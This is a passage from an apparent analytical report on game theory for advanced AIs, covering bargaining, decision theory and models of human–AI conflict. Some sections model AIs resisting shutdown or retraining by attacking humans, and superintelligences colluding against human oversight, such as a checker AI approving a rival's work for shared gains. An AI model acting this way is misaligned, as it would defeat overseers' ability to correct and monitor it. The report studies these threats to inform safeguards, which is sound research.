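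But A might commit to demanding 80 before it learns B's policy, because it expects B to be softer. That could be the best choice ex ante even if it turns out badly. Making a demand that B's policy punishes is irrational only if A knows the policy, a condition that the policy's defenders leave out when they call such demands irrational. B can't be sure that A will adapt to B's policy, since B itself refuses to adapt to A's demand for fear of exploitation.

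The AIs may also disagree about what is fair. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of two people who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. One concert gives the larger total payoff and the other a more equal one. A rule that maximizes the total will clash with a rule that favours equality, and both are reasonable. Standard utility numbers can't settle the matter, because they aren't comparable between people. The AIs could try to agree on a rule first, but each rule favours one of them, so they would face another bargaining problem, and the same difficulty can recur at every further level.

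It also argues that human developers may be better placed than their more capable AIs to agree on a rule, because developers know less about which side each rule would favour. If so, greater foresight could make agreement harder.

Proportional penalties limit the damage from honest disagreements. If A believes 60 is its fair share, B's policy leads to a fight only about one time in six.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a procedure that could do better. Each agent first offers the division it considers fair, then makes further offers, each worse for itself than the last and slightly worse for the other side too. Suppose A thinks A should get 60 and B 40, while B thinks each should get 50. Each concession reduces the share of the AI that makes it by 2 points and the other AI's share by 1 point. After ten concessions each, both are offering 40 for A and 30 for B, so they settle on that and leave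 the rest of the computing power unused.

This wastes 30 points, but a fight would have wasted all 100. The procedure also discourages exaggeration. If A had claimed its fair share was 70, the offers would have met at 30 for A and 10 for B.

However, both AIs have to take part, and DiGiovanni explains why one of them might refuse. Suppose A is confident that B would back down in an ordinary dispute. If A joins the procedure, B will know that they will avoid the worst kind of fight, so B may demand more. A might therefore do better to stay out. B could promise to demand no more than it would have if A had stayed out, but A would then have to verify what B would have done in a situation that never arose.

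### Updateless choice

An AI could also try to stay out of commitment races by being updateless instead of committing early. An updateless agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows. If a rival has already committed to insisting on its demand, an updateless AI may refuse to yield, because a policy of refusing could have discouraged the rival from committing. It doesn't need to rush, so it has time to notice a compromise that it would have missed by locking in a demand at the start.

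Updateless decision-making helps with commitments that an AI would make only because it had not thought enough. But two updateless AIs that ignore what they learn about each other's demands still face the original game of Chicken, where their starting beliefs may lead both to insist. Each must also convince the other that it is updateless, which may be difficult.

### Making a clash less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested in 2022 that rivals could make failed bargaining less destructive without changing the bargaining itself. They called this a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the agents would otherwise have played. For example, two countries that would go to war over some territory might tell their delegates to hold a lottery instead, in which each country's chance of getting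 the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

AIs could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war. Or an AI could adopt a surrogate goal by coming to care about preventing something harmless as much as it cares about preventing real harm. Clifton's example is a simulation of clouds. A rival could then extract the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds, and nobody would be hurt if the AI refused and the rival carried out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that this works only if the surrogate goal is credible, since otherwise the rival has no reason to switch to the harmless threat.

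DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé build safe Pareto improvements into programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default, such as always insisting. When two of these programs meet, they compute what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful, each program lists other outcomes it would accept, all at least as good for both sides as the default result. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is on both. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

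The AIs could still face the same bargaining problem when choosing what to list, since A might list only the outcome that gives A 80, and B only the one that gives B 80. But DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the AIs will be willing to list enough outcomes for each to get at least the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In Chicken, that payoff is 20. Suppose A lists the outcome that gives A 80 and B 20, then adds one that gives each of them 20. B has no reason to hold out for the added outcome, because it would also get 20 by accepting the first one. Adding the outcome therefore doesn't weaken A's position, and the same reasoning applies to B.

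The AIs might get 20 each by taking a fifth of the computing power each and leaving the rest idle. This is a poor result when each could have had 50, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't always guarantee anything better. However, the guarantee doesn't depend on how destructive a fight would be, so each AI would still get 20 even if it would have lost 1,000 by fighting.

The safety net could also tempt the AIs to demand more. If each AI counts on getting 20 after a clash, it gets 80 by insisting and 50 by yielding when the other yields, and 20 either way when the other insists. Insisting is therefore never worse. If both always insisted, each would get 20, less than the 32 each expected in the equilibrium where they randomized and sometimes fought.

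To prevent this, an AI could offer the safety net only to rivals whose demands don't depend on whether the AI takes part. DiGiovanni calls this property participation independence and leaves open whether it is enough. For example, a rival might demand 60 percent whether or not the AI takes part, but it might have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the AI would refuse.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

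- The AIs know each other's payoffs.
- They choose their programs independently and can read each other's programs exactly.
- They choose to renegotiate, and to list more outcomes, whenever this doesn't lower their expected payoff.
- Each is certain that its rival won't treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate.

DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the central argument may not require the AIs to commit independently. The last assumption is more contentious. In its favour, an AI could offer the safety net only to rivals that don't bargain harder against those who offer it, so bargaining harder would lose a rival the benefit it was after. But a rival might respond only to crude information, such as whether an AI uses safe Pareto improvements at all. DiGiovanni also says that the main algorithm in the 2024 paper needs reworking because it offers the safety net unconditionally,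 which rivals could exploit. A conditional offer would require the AIs to verify how each other's programs would have behaved in other circumstances, as in Yudkowsky's procedure. Surrogate goals might avoid this, because a rival may need to check only that the AI's goals have changed.

Despite these difficulties, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict. He thinks extreme demands will not be the norm, because they are riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept. He also thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone telling them to. He worries that they or their developers might make this impossible by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and if a war between AIs then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

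## Would advanced AIs cooperate because they reason alike?

Two AIs that can read each other's programs can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because submitting the right program causes the other side to cooperate. If they can neither read each other's code nor communicate, but each knows that the other reasons almost exactly as it does, each still gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if they are bound to reach the same decision, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect.

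In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) tried this idea on twenty friends. Each sent him one letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which he used as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected.

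Hofstadter thought that reason required the twenty players to cooperate. He argued that a valid argument should convince every rational person, so rational players in the same position must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different counties who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. Either all twenty players cooperate or all twenty defect, and everyone prefers that all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way, expect the others to do so, expect the others to expect this, and so on without end.

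Fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other motives. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected. One defector had lost sleep trying to justify cooperating, but he couldn't get past the fact that his choice would not affect anyone else's.

The comparison with arithmetic supports Hofstadter's claim that all rational players will give the same answer, but not his conclusion that they will cooperate. Someone who accepts dominance reasoning can agree that they will all answer alike and predict that they will all defect. The schoolchildren write 39 because it is the right answer, whether or not they would like everyone to write it. To reach cooperation, Hofstadter also needs the premise that a player should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike.

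### A Newcomb problem for each prisoner

Philosophers were already arguing about that premise when they discussed Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before you choose, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whatever she did, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. But people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

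The philosopher David Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagines two prisoners who can each take $1,000, and who each receive $1 million if the other leaves the thousand. For each prisoner, the other plays the part of the predictor. Nobody has to make an actual prediction, in advance or at all. It is enough that something outside the prisoner's control tends to match the prisoner's choice. A good way to predict someone is to put a replica of them in the same situation and see what it does, and a fellow prisoner is a replica, though usually a poor one. (José Luis Bermúdez later challenged this argument, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends it.)

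Even a very unreliable replica can create the puzzle. Lewis calculates that its average reliability only has to exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these sums, the threshold is 50.05 percent. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has the same structure, since each AI gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. So *r* is 1/3, and the threshold is 2/3.

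Lewis would defect even if he were certain that the other prisoner would make the same choice. His choice doesn't affect what the other prisoner does, and defecting leaves him $1,000 better off either way.

### Which probabilities to use

A rational player weighs each payoff by its probability, but decision theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the player chooses a particular act. Suppose AI A thinks AI B's choice will match its own with probability *p*, whichever option A chooses. Cooperating is worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates if *p* is above 2/3. If *p* is 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.3.

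Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what it would cause. A's choice has no effect on B's, so a causal reasoner uses the same probability of B cooperating, *q*, for both options. Cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + 1, so defecting is better by 1 however strongly their choices are correlated.

An evidential reasoner may expect its rival to cooperate and still defect. Suppose A thinks there is a 95 percent chance that B will cooperate if A does, and a 90 percent chance if A defects. A's expected payoff is 2.85 from cooperating and 3.7 from defecting, so A defects. A would cooperate only if doing so raised the chance of B cooperating by more than about 33 percentage points. An AI that already knows which way it is leaning may learn little about its rival from its own final choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) mentions that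 some versions of evidential decision theory recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory. A functional reasoner treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best, given that anything else computing the same function will produce the same output. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to the same sum. An agent facing its twin cooperates because the twin computes the same function and so will cooperate too.

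Functional decision theory ignores correlations that don't arise in this way. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A simple evidential reasoner refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Causal and functional reasoners smoke, because their decision has no effect on whether they have the lesion. *Cheating Death in Damascus* criticises evidential decision theory for treating spurious correlations as relevant, and causal decision theory for dismissing relevant ones as spurious. If two AIs had behaved very similarly in the past, an evidential reasoner would count that as a reason to cooperate, but a functional reasoner would first check whether they behaved alike because they reason alike.

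So the rational choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the decision theory used, even though defection is the dominant strategy. Two AIs could have the same payoffs, make no mistakes and each believe that its rival will match its choice 90 percent of the time, yet the one using evidential decision theory would cooperate and the one using causal decision theory would defect. If they learned that they used different theories, both would defect, because the evidential reasoner would expect the causal one to defect regardless of its own choice.

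### Would capable agents settle on one theory?

The main argument that advanced AIs would cooperate is that agents do better when they cooperate with others who reason like them. Yudkowsky and Soares judge agents by the average utility they could expect if they faced the same dilemma repeatedly. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, two agents using functional decision theory get $1 million each, while two using causal decision theory get $1,000 each. If capable agents adopt whatever reasoning does better, advanced AIs should cooperate with each other. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Superintelligent AIs* also considers it plausible that AIs will take non-causal connections between their decisions into account, and adds that these connections may matter more to AIs than to other agents because AIs' source code can be read and copied.

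But a causal reasoner can get many of the same benefits by committing in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it would gladly commit to taking one box if the predictor had not yet made her prediction. Similarly, a causal AI about to be copied would want to commit to cooperating if it knew the copies would face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both copies would inherit the commitment, so making it would cause both to cooperate.

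Committing in advance doesn't help a causal AI that failed to foresee the dilemma, or that faces a similar AI built by someone else. An AI that uses functional decision theory needs no commitment in such cases, which Yudkowsky and Soares count as an advantage. However, it gains only if the other AI's decision depends on the same reasoning. A causal AI that switched to functional decision theory on the spot and cooperated would get 0 if its rival had not switched too.

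Whether functional or causal decision theory is better also depends on the standard of comparison, since each does better by its own. Defenders of causal decision theory say that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that one can invent a predictor who rewards any foolish rule, such as always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, not to how they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. *On Functional Decision Theory* points out that this reply assumes we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. A causal reasoner instead judges a single act by what it adds to a situation that is already settled.

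We could try to avoid this dispute by asking which agents would end up with the most resources. Suppose 60 percent of a large population are functional reasoners and 40 percent are causal reasoners. They meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma and can't tell each other apart. If the functional reasoners all cooperate, each gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average. If they all defected, each would get 1, so by their own standard they are right to cooperate. But the causal reasoners get 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8. If the agents who earn most multiply fastest, the causal reasoners will take over. If the functional reasoners could recognize each other, they could cooperate only among themselves and would do at least as well as the causal reasoners.

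Training could have the same effect. Suppose developers have many copies of an AI play each other and reinforce the answers that score above average. If a share *c* of the copies cooperate, a cooperator scores 3*c* on average and a defector scores 3*c* + 1. Training therefore favours defection until every copy defects and scores 1, although each would score 3 if they all cooperated. Rewarding the copies for their joint score would favour cooperation instead. An AI's decision theory may depend on training choices like this rather than on how capable it is.

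Some evidence suggests that today's models are moving in the same direction. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that the early 2026 models it examined take one box in Newcomb's problem but smoke in the lesion problem, the combination that functional decision theory recommends. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that more capable models tended to have attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory.

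This is evidence that opinions converge, but not that they are correct. DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, distinguishes correct answers from preferences. According to the research group Epoch AI, 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 ask which choices a model favours, and Epoch AI leaves these out of its scores because they have no objectively correct answers. A model can thus become excellent at working out what each theory recommends without showing that any of the theories is right. Models may also agree because they learned from many of the same texts.

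### The same theory, different choices

AIs that share a decision theory may still choose differently, because their decision procedures also include how they interpret evidence about their rival. Suppose two evidential reasoners learn that they are "50 percent similar". The first takes this to mean that its rival has an even chance of making the same choice and otherwise makes the opposite one. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so it defects. The second thinks that its rival has an even chance of copying its choice and otherwise defects. It expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates and the first exploits it.

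Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations when they gave nine AI models similarity scores from 0 to 100 percent before a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second was more common. Six of the models always defected at 0 percent and switched to full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100 percent, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 percent, but never above that. None of these was among the most capable models of late 2026, so the differences could shrink. But they may not, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that a model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability.

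Some of the models were also too easily convinced that they were similar to the other player. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which reveal nothing about how anyone reasons, only two recognized it as noise. A hostile AI could exploit this by faking a high score.

More intelligent players may also be quicker to doubt each other. Hofstadter describes a game in which twenty people each have a button, and anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. A player who treats the others' choices as independent of each other and of her own should press if she thinks each of them has more than about an 11 percent chance of pressing. At first it seems obvious that nobody should press, but a player who notices a slight doubt in herself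 may conclude that the others have it too. That gives her a better reason for doubt, and so on until everyone presses. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that slow thinkers would be more likely to get the $1,000 than brilliant logicians.

### Chicken between unlike AIs

Exact copies can cooperate more easily in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they always choose alike, they get 50 each by yielding and nothing by insisting, so evidential and functional reasoners yield and share the computing power. An evidential reasoner yields if it thinks the chance that the other will choose the same way is above about 55 percent, compared with 67 percent for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

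The argument that two advanced AIs would cooperate because they reason alike relies on their being in the same position. Fourny (2017), who formally defines superrationality, also works with symmetric games, in which the players could swap places without changing the game. Rivals with different goals and histories may not agree on what choosing alike would mean.

Suppose AI A paid for 70 percent of some computing power worth 100 and thinks shares should follow payment. AI B thinks they should split it equally. Each can insist on its own rule or defer by taking only the share the other's rule gives it. If both insist, A demands 70 and B demands 50, which adds up to more than 100, and they fight.

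| Dispute over a rule (A's payoff first) | B defers | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A defers** | 50, 30 | 50, 50 |
| **A insists** | 70, 30 | 0, 0 |

If the AIs were certain to choose alike, both would defer, avoiding a fight but leaving 20 of the computing power unused. But they have less reason to expect a match than two copies do, because the same reasoning can lead them to different choices. For example, if both are evidential reasoners who put the chance of a match at 35 percent, A defers and B insists.

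If the two AIs see no connection between their choices, they are playing ordinary Chicken, and they will fight if each is confident enough that the other will defer. A superrational AI would follow the rule it wants everyone to follow, but A would want everyone to divide by payment, and B would want everyone to divide equally.

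## Do rational AIs attack humans or ally against them?

This report has so far mostly considered rivalry between two AIs of similar strength, but two influential arguments concern people and AIs. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law people and AIs will probably attack each other, even though both lose by doing so. According to *AGI Ruin*, many superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

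### Two comparisons that make attack dominant

Under present law an AI has no rights or duties and belongs to the company that built it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI whose goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent is worth much less to the company than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The company therefore has a strong reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. The AI has a reason to resist, because it could not pursue its goals afterwards. If it did resist, the authorities would help the company. The company benefits from a shutdown, but everyone who might help the company shares the risk that the AI retaliates.

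The model has two players, humans and AIs, and each either attacks or ignores the other. Attacking means trying to stop the other side permanently, by shutdown, retraining or violence, because a rival that recovered could strike back.

| Humans and AIs under present law | Attack | Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These payoffs are based on four assumptions: a successful attacker can use the resources its victim would have used, attacks destroy some resources, attacking is better than having to defend against an attack, and two attacks destroy more than one does.

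Attack is dominant because it is worth more than ignoring, whatever the opponent does. Against a peaceful opponent, attacking is worth 5,000 and ignoring is worth 3,000. Against an attacker, fighting back is worth 1,000 and ignoring is worth 0. Peace is worth more than mutual attack, so the result is wasteful, but this does not affect which choice is dominant.

The first comparison depends on how much an attack destroys. At peace, each side has 3,000. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 of the combined 6,000 and leaves the attacker with the other 5,000. If it destroyed 3,500 instead, the attacker would get only 2,500, less than it gets from peace. Attack would still be the best response to attack, but peace would now be the best response to peace. The game would then be a Stag Hunt, in which common knowledge of rationality rules out neither peace nor war. Each side should keep the peace if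 it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

The second comparison would also change if a war between two attackers were so destructive that each would rather submit. Fighting back would then no longer be the best response to an attack. Together, the two comparisons give four possible games.

| | Fighting back beats submitting | Submitting beats fighting back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking a peaceful rival beats peace** | Prisoner's Dilemma: both attack | Chicken: each wants the other to submit |
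| **Peace beats attacking a peaceful rival** | Stag Hunt: peace and war are both equilibria | Neither side ever gains by attacking |

The players are equally rational in all four games. If one writer says that rational rivals must attack and another says that they never will, each could be right about the game they have in mind.

### What legal rights would change

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects people to destroy it has nothing more to lose. They first consider giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, but companies could still make an AI work almost entirely for them.

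| Basic protections (AI's payoff first) | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Exploiting the AI is the dominant strategy for humans. An AI that knows humans are rational expects this and obeys, because obeying is worth 1,500 to it and attacking is worth 1,000. This result is peaceful but odd, because the AI would do better to attack if people became kinder and left it alone.

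The arrangement is also fragile. An AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to ignoring it, so the two sides must have more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but no set of basic protections could maintain peace.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. A contract not to attack would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful takeover. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing power. The AI also needs property rights so that no one can confiscate its earnings, and a right to sue so that people can't force it to accept their terms by threatening to destroy it.

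Enough of this trade turns the game into a Stag Hunt. Each side then does better by keeping the peace if the other does, but still does better by attacking if the other attacks. The peace is precarious if trade is worth barely more than a one-sided attack. But if trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a one-in-six chance that the other side will keep the peace is enough to make peace the better choice.

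Rights could also affect what each side expects. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights before they become dangerous. People could still take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it would be a costly signal that they mean to keep the peace. But Salib and Goldstein also argue that granting rights early carries little risk, because people would probably unite against AIs that did something frightening, whatever rights those AIs had. An AI that foresaw this would find the rights less reassuring.

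The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, because weak AIs pose no great threat with or without rights, and rights would not restrain an overwhelmingly strong one. But rights could help a moderately powerful AI become overwhelmingly strong, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore bar AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a general right to privacy or a general right to copy themselves. Whether a rational AI would accept these limits depends on what it could gain by breaking them.

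### More players and more options

Others have extended the model by changing who faces the AI and how much the two sides depend on each other. In the table below, a side that is attacked and doesn't fight back gets 0, except in the last row, where the state gets 400 and the AI gets 200.

| Situation | Peace, for each side | Human side attacks alone | AI attacks alone | Both attack (human side first) | Result |
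|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps run supply chains and power grids | 3,500 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 500, 500 | Both attack |
| AI also needs people to maintain its hardware | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 500, 500 | Stag Hunt |
| AI still depends on the company that built it | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500, 200 | Stag Hunt |
| AI no longer depends on that company | 4,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 800, 800 | Both attack |
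| AI and a state depend on each other | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,800 | 1,000, 700 | Stag Hunt |

In the first row, people would keep the peace if they expected the AI to do so. But the AI does better by attacking no matter what people do, so people who know it is rational will attack too. Both sides then fight, even though only one prefers conquest to peace.

When the AI needs people to maintain its hardware, the game has a third equilibrium, in which the AI attacks with probability 0.8 and people attack with probability two thirds. These probabilities show how strongly each side can suspect the other of attacking before peace breaks down, not how likely war is. Attacking is rational for people only if they think the AI is more than 80 percent likely to attack.

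The two rows about the company describe the same AI at different times. A company that foresees the later situation has a reason to attack while the AI still depends on it, just as a declining state may attack a rising one. If so, the early situation is less peaceful than its payoffs suggest.

A further extension gives a state and an AI a third option each. The state can grant the AI resources in stages, with safeguards, and the AI can make itself so useful that the state would lose a lot by removing it. If both do this, each gets 4,800, the best outcome in the game for both. Ignoring the other side is now strictly dominated, and attacking never gives a player more than the third option does. Rational players still might not cooperate, because a player who is certain of being attacked gets 500 from either attacking or the third option, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If both sides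 had the slightest doubt that they would be attacked, they would choose the third option, but they could again end up at war if fighting back were worth even a little more.

Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to eliminate people but also easier to stay out of their way, so we can't predict from its ability alone which it would choose. Some writers who make this point hope that a very capable AI would avoid people, as people mostly avoid jellyfish. But an AI that ignored people could still ruin them as a side effect, as people have done to many rainforest species.

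### Would many superintelligences side with each other?

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. This fits a single AI and its copies if they share goals, but AIs with different goals might be rivals, and people could hope to play them off against each other. *AGI Ruin* argues that the 20 superintelligences in its example would instead cooperate with each other and exclude humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so can't join the schemes that AIs use to coordinate.

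*AGI Ruin* applies the argument to having one AI check another's work. In its example, the AI being checked secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. If the checker can verify that the other AI is committed to sharing what they would gain together, it has a reason to approve the work. More generally, *AGI Ruin* argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

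The prediction combines four claims:

- An alliance of AIs against people is an equilibrium.
- The AIs would reach this equilibrium rather than another.
- They could verify each other's commitments.
- People could not take part.

Rationality alone doesn't determine whether AIs attack humans or ally against them. Suppose people ask two AIs to report any plot against humans. If both AIs join a plot, they take over and each gets a payoff of 50. If only one joins, the other reports it, and people shut down the plotter and reward the AI that reported it. If neither joins, nothing changes and each gets 30.

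| Two AIs | Join a plot | Stay loyal and report |
|---|---|---|
| **Join a plot** | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| **Stay loyal and report** | 40, 0 | 30, 30 |

This is another Stag Hunt, in which the alliance and loyalty are both equilibria. Both AIs prefer the alliance, so payoff dominance favours it. But an AI should join only if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will, so risk dominance favours loyalty.

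If people raise the reward for reporting from 40 to 60, loyalty becomes the dominant strategy, although both AIs would still prefer 50 each to 30 each. The AIs are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which protects people.

This protection could fail if the AIs can read each other's programs, because conditional commitments then make the alliance an equilibrium again. Two AIs might also ally without reading each other's programs if each took its own choice as strong evidence of the other's. A generous reward therefore protects people best when the AIs can't verify or predict each other.

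The promise of a reward also has to be credible, because an AI that reports a plot must trust people to reward it later, when they may no longer need its help. People could make the promise more believable by giving part of the reward in advance or by building a record of keeping such promises. They would not have to read either AI's code to run this scheme, but they would have to be able to tell true reports from false ones. That could be very hard if the AIs were far more capable than people, especially since AIs could invent plots to earn rewards.

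Even AIs that can verify each other perfectly still have to divide the gains. They could share equally, but an AI that contributed more computing power might demand more. The same bargaining problem can lead two AIs to fight even when they can read each other's programs. Twenty superintelligences would have to solve it before they could act as a single agent.

### Who can make a deal with whom

People might also compete with the AIs for allies. Suppose two AIs and humanity are dividing 90 units of resources, and any two of the three could join forces and take all 90. If the AIs agree to take 45 each, people can offer AI A 60 and keep 30. AI B would then get nothing, so it could offer people 45, which is better for them than 30. No division is safe from such offers, because the two parties with the smallest shares always have 60 or less between them and could get 90 by joining forces.

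If everyone could make and keep promises equally well, an alliance of AIs would be no more natural than an alliance between people and one AI. The AIs would have an advantage if they trusted only each other's promises, because A would then turn down the offer of 60. They would also have an advantage if people became so weak that people and one AI together could no longer defeat the other AI. People would then have nothing to offer as allies, even if everyone trusted them.

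Those who expect AIs to side with each other also argue that the powerful often combine against the weak, without any loyalty to each other, because they can negotiate faster and understand each other better. This argument needs neither readable code nor an unusual decision theory. Suppose two industrial nations both want a tribe's land, but hate each other more than they hate the tribe. The tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. But the nations' envoys meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. One side hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, and the other side makes a better offer. After many such meetings, the nations reach a deal that suits them both before the tribe can reply.

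This seems more plausible than expecting AIs to cooperate merely because they are AIs. If two of them could exchange thousands of proposals while a human negotiator read one, people would be at a great disadvantage. But exchanging more proposals doesn't guarantee a deal, and rival powers sometimes take weaker allies. Britain and France both fought alongside Native American nations in North America. Those nations still lost much of their land later, so being a useful ally in one war may bring little lasting security.

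The AIs might also leave people out because every additional partner needs a share. If 20 AIs split everything equally, each gets 5 percent, but if they include humanity as an equal partner, each gets about 4.8 percent. An AI that cares only about its expected share would exclude people only if their chance of defeating the alliance and leaving it with nothing were below one in 21. Because the AIs gain so little by excluding people, even a weak ability to resist could get humanity a share.

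### Why an alliance might break

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) is much more optimistic than *AGI Ruin* about using very capable AIs to check each other. His argument concerns systems that answer questions, not agents with goals of their own. He holds that people can readily keep even superintelligent systems of this kind from colluding, and so can use them to work on AI safety. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts the argument, asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligence. One crucial factor is how hard it is to establish collusion among systems that differ in what they know and do.

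The reporting game shows why the number and diversity of AIs could matter. Suppose there are 20 AIs, with the original payoffs, and one report is enough to expose the plot. An AI should join only if it is more than 75 percent sure that all 19 others will. If it thinks the others decide independently, it needs to be about 98.5 percent sure of each one. If the 20 are near copies that will almost certainly choose alike, 75 percent confidence in any one of them is almost enough. So 20 copies of one AI are only slightly harder to unite than two AIs, but 20 AIs with different training and information may be much harder.

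Having fewer AIs gives less protection. Some people who find Drexler's argument convincing for large, carefully designed groups still expect two superintelligences to collude if they just debate each other in front of a human judge. Diversity also helps only while people can act on an AI's report of a plot. If the plotters could win even after being exposed, the AI that reported them might get no reward, so it would have less reason to stay loyal.

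An AI might also fear that its partners would turn on it after a victory. The AIs would still need electricity, repairs and new hardware, which people now provide. If these dangers reduced the value of the alliance from 50 to 35 for each AI, reporting would be the dominant strategy even with the original reward of 40.

AIs that developed gradually within human institutions might use existing law as a focal point, each following it because it expected the others to. The usual objection is that they could agree on new rules once they no longer needed people. An AI that invented a weapon able to kill everyone and destroy all its rivals would not need allies. With a weapon that worked only against people, it could kill them and continue dealing with its rivals. If the weapon worked against everyone, but the AI had committed to spare those who could verify its commitment and make the same one,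 the other AIs might survive while people did not.

These scenarios assume that the AI gains by killing people and does not fear the consequences. They don't show that every group of superintelligences would unite, and no proof could, because some possible minds would betray the group and others would gladly cooperate with people. An AI that betrayed the others might do so for its own ends rather than to help people. *AGI Ruin*'s claim is better understood as a forecast about the kinds of AI that developers are likely to build.

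### What rationality contributes

In Salib and Goldstein's original game, rationality determines whether the two sides attack, but only because of the payoffs. If both sides prefer peace to conquest, the result depends on what each side expects the other to do, which laws and past conduct can influence. Whether they prefer peace depends on how much an attack would destroy, what the two sides can offer each other and how long they can keep offering it.

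The prediction that AIs will ally against people depends less on rationality than on power, communication and verification. A rational AI will join or desert such an alliance, whichever it expects to gain more from. Power determines whether people can punish the AIs that plot against them and reward those that don't. Communication affects which offers each party hears in time, and verification affects which promises it can believe. Superintelligence could give AIs an advantage in all three. Two perfectly rational AIs without any of these advantages would have no more reason to side with each other than with people.

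## How do people and current AI models play these games?

No one has observed two ideally rational agents playing a game. But if rationality determined how games end, more skilled players should play more alike, and players should change their choices when they learn that an opponent is more rational. Economists have tested both predictions on chess players, and other researchers have since had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play similar games.

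### Chess players in the centipede game

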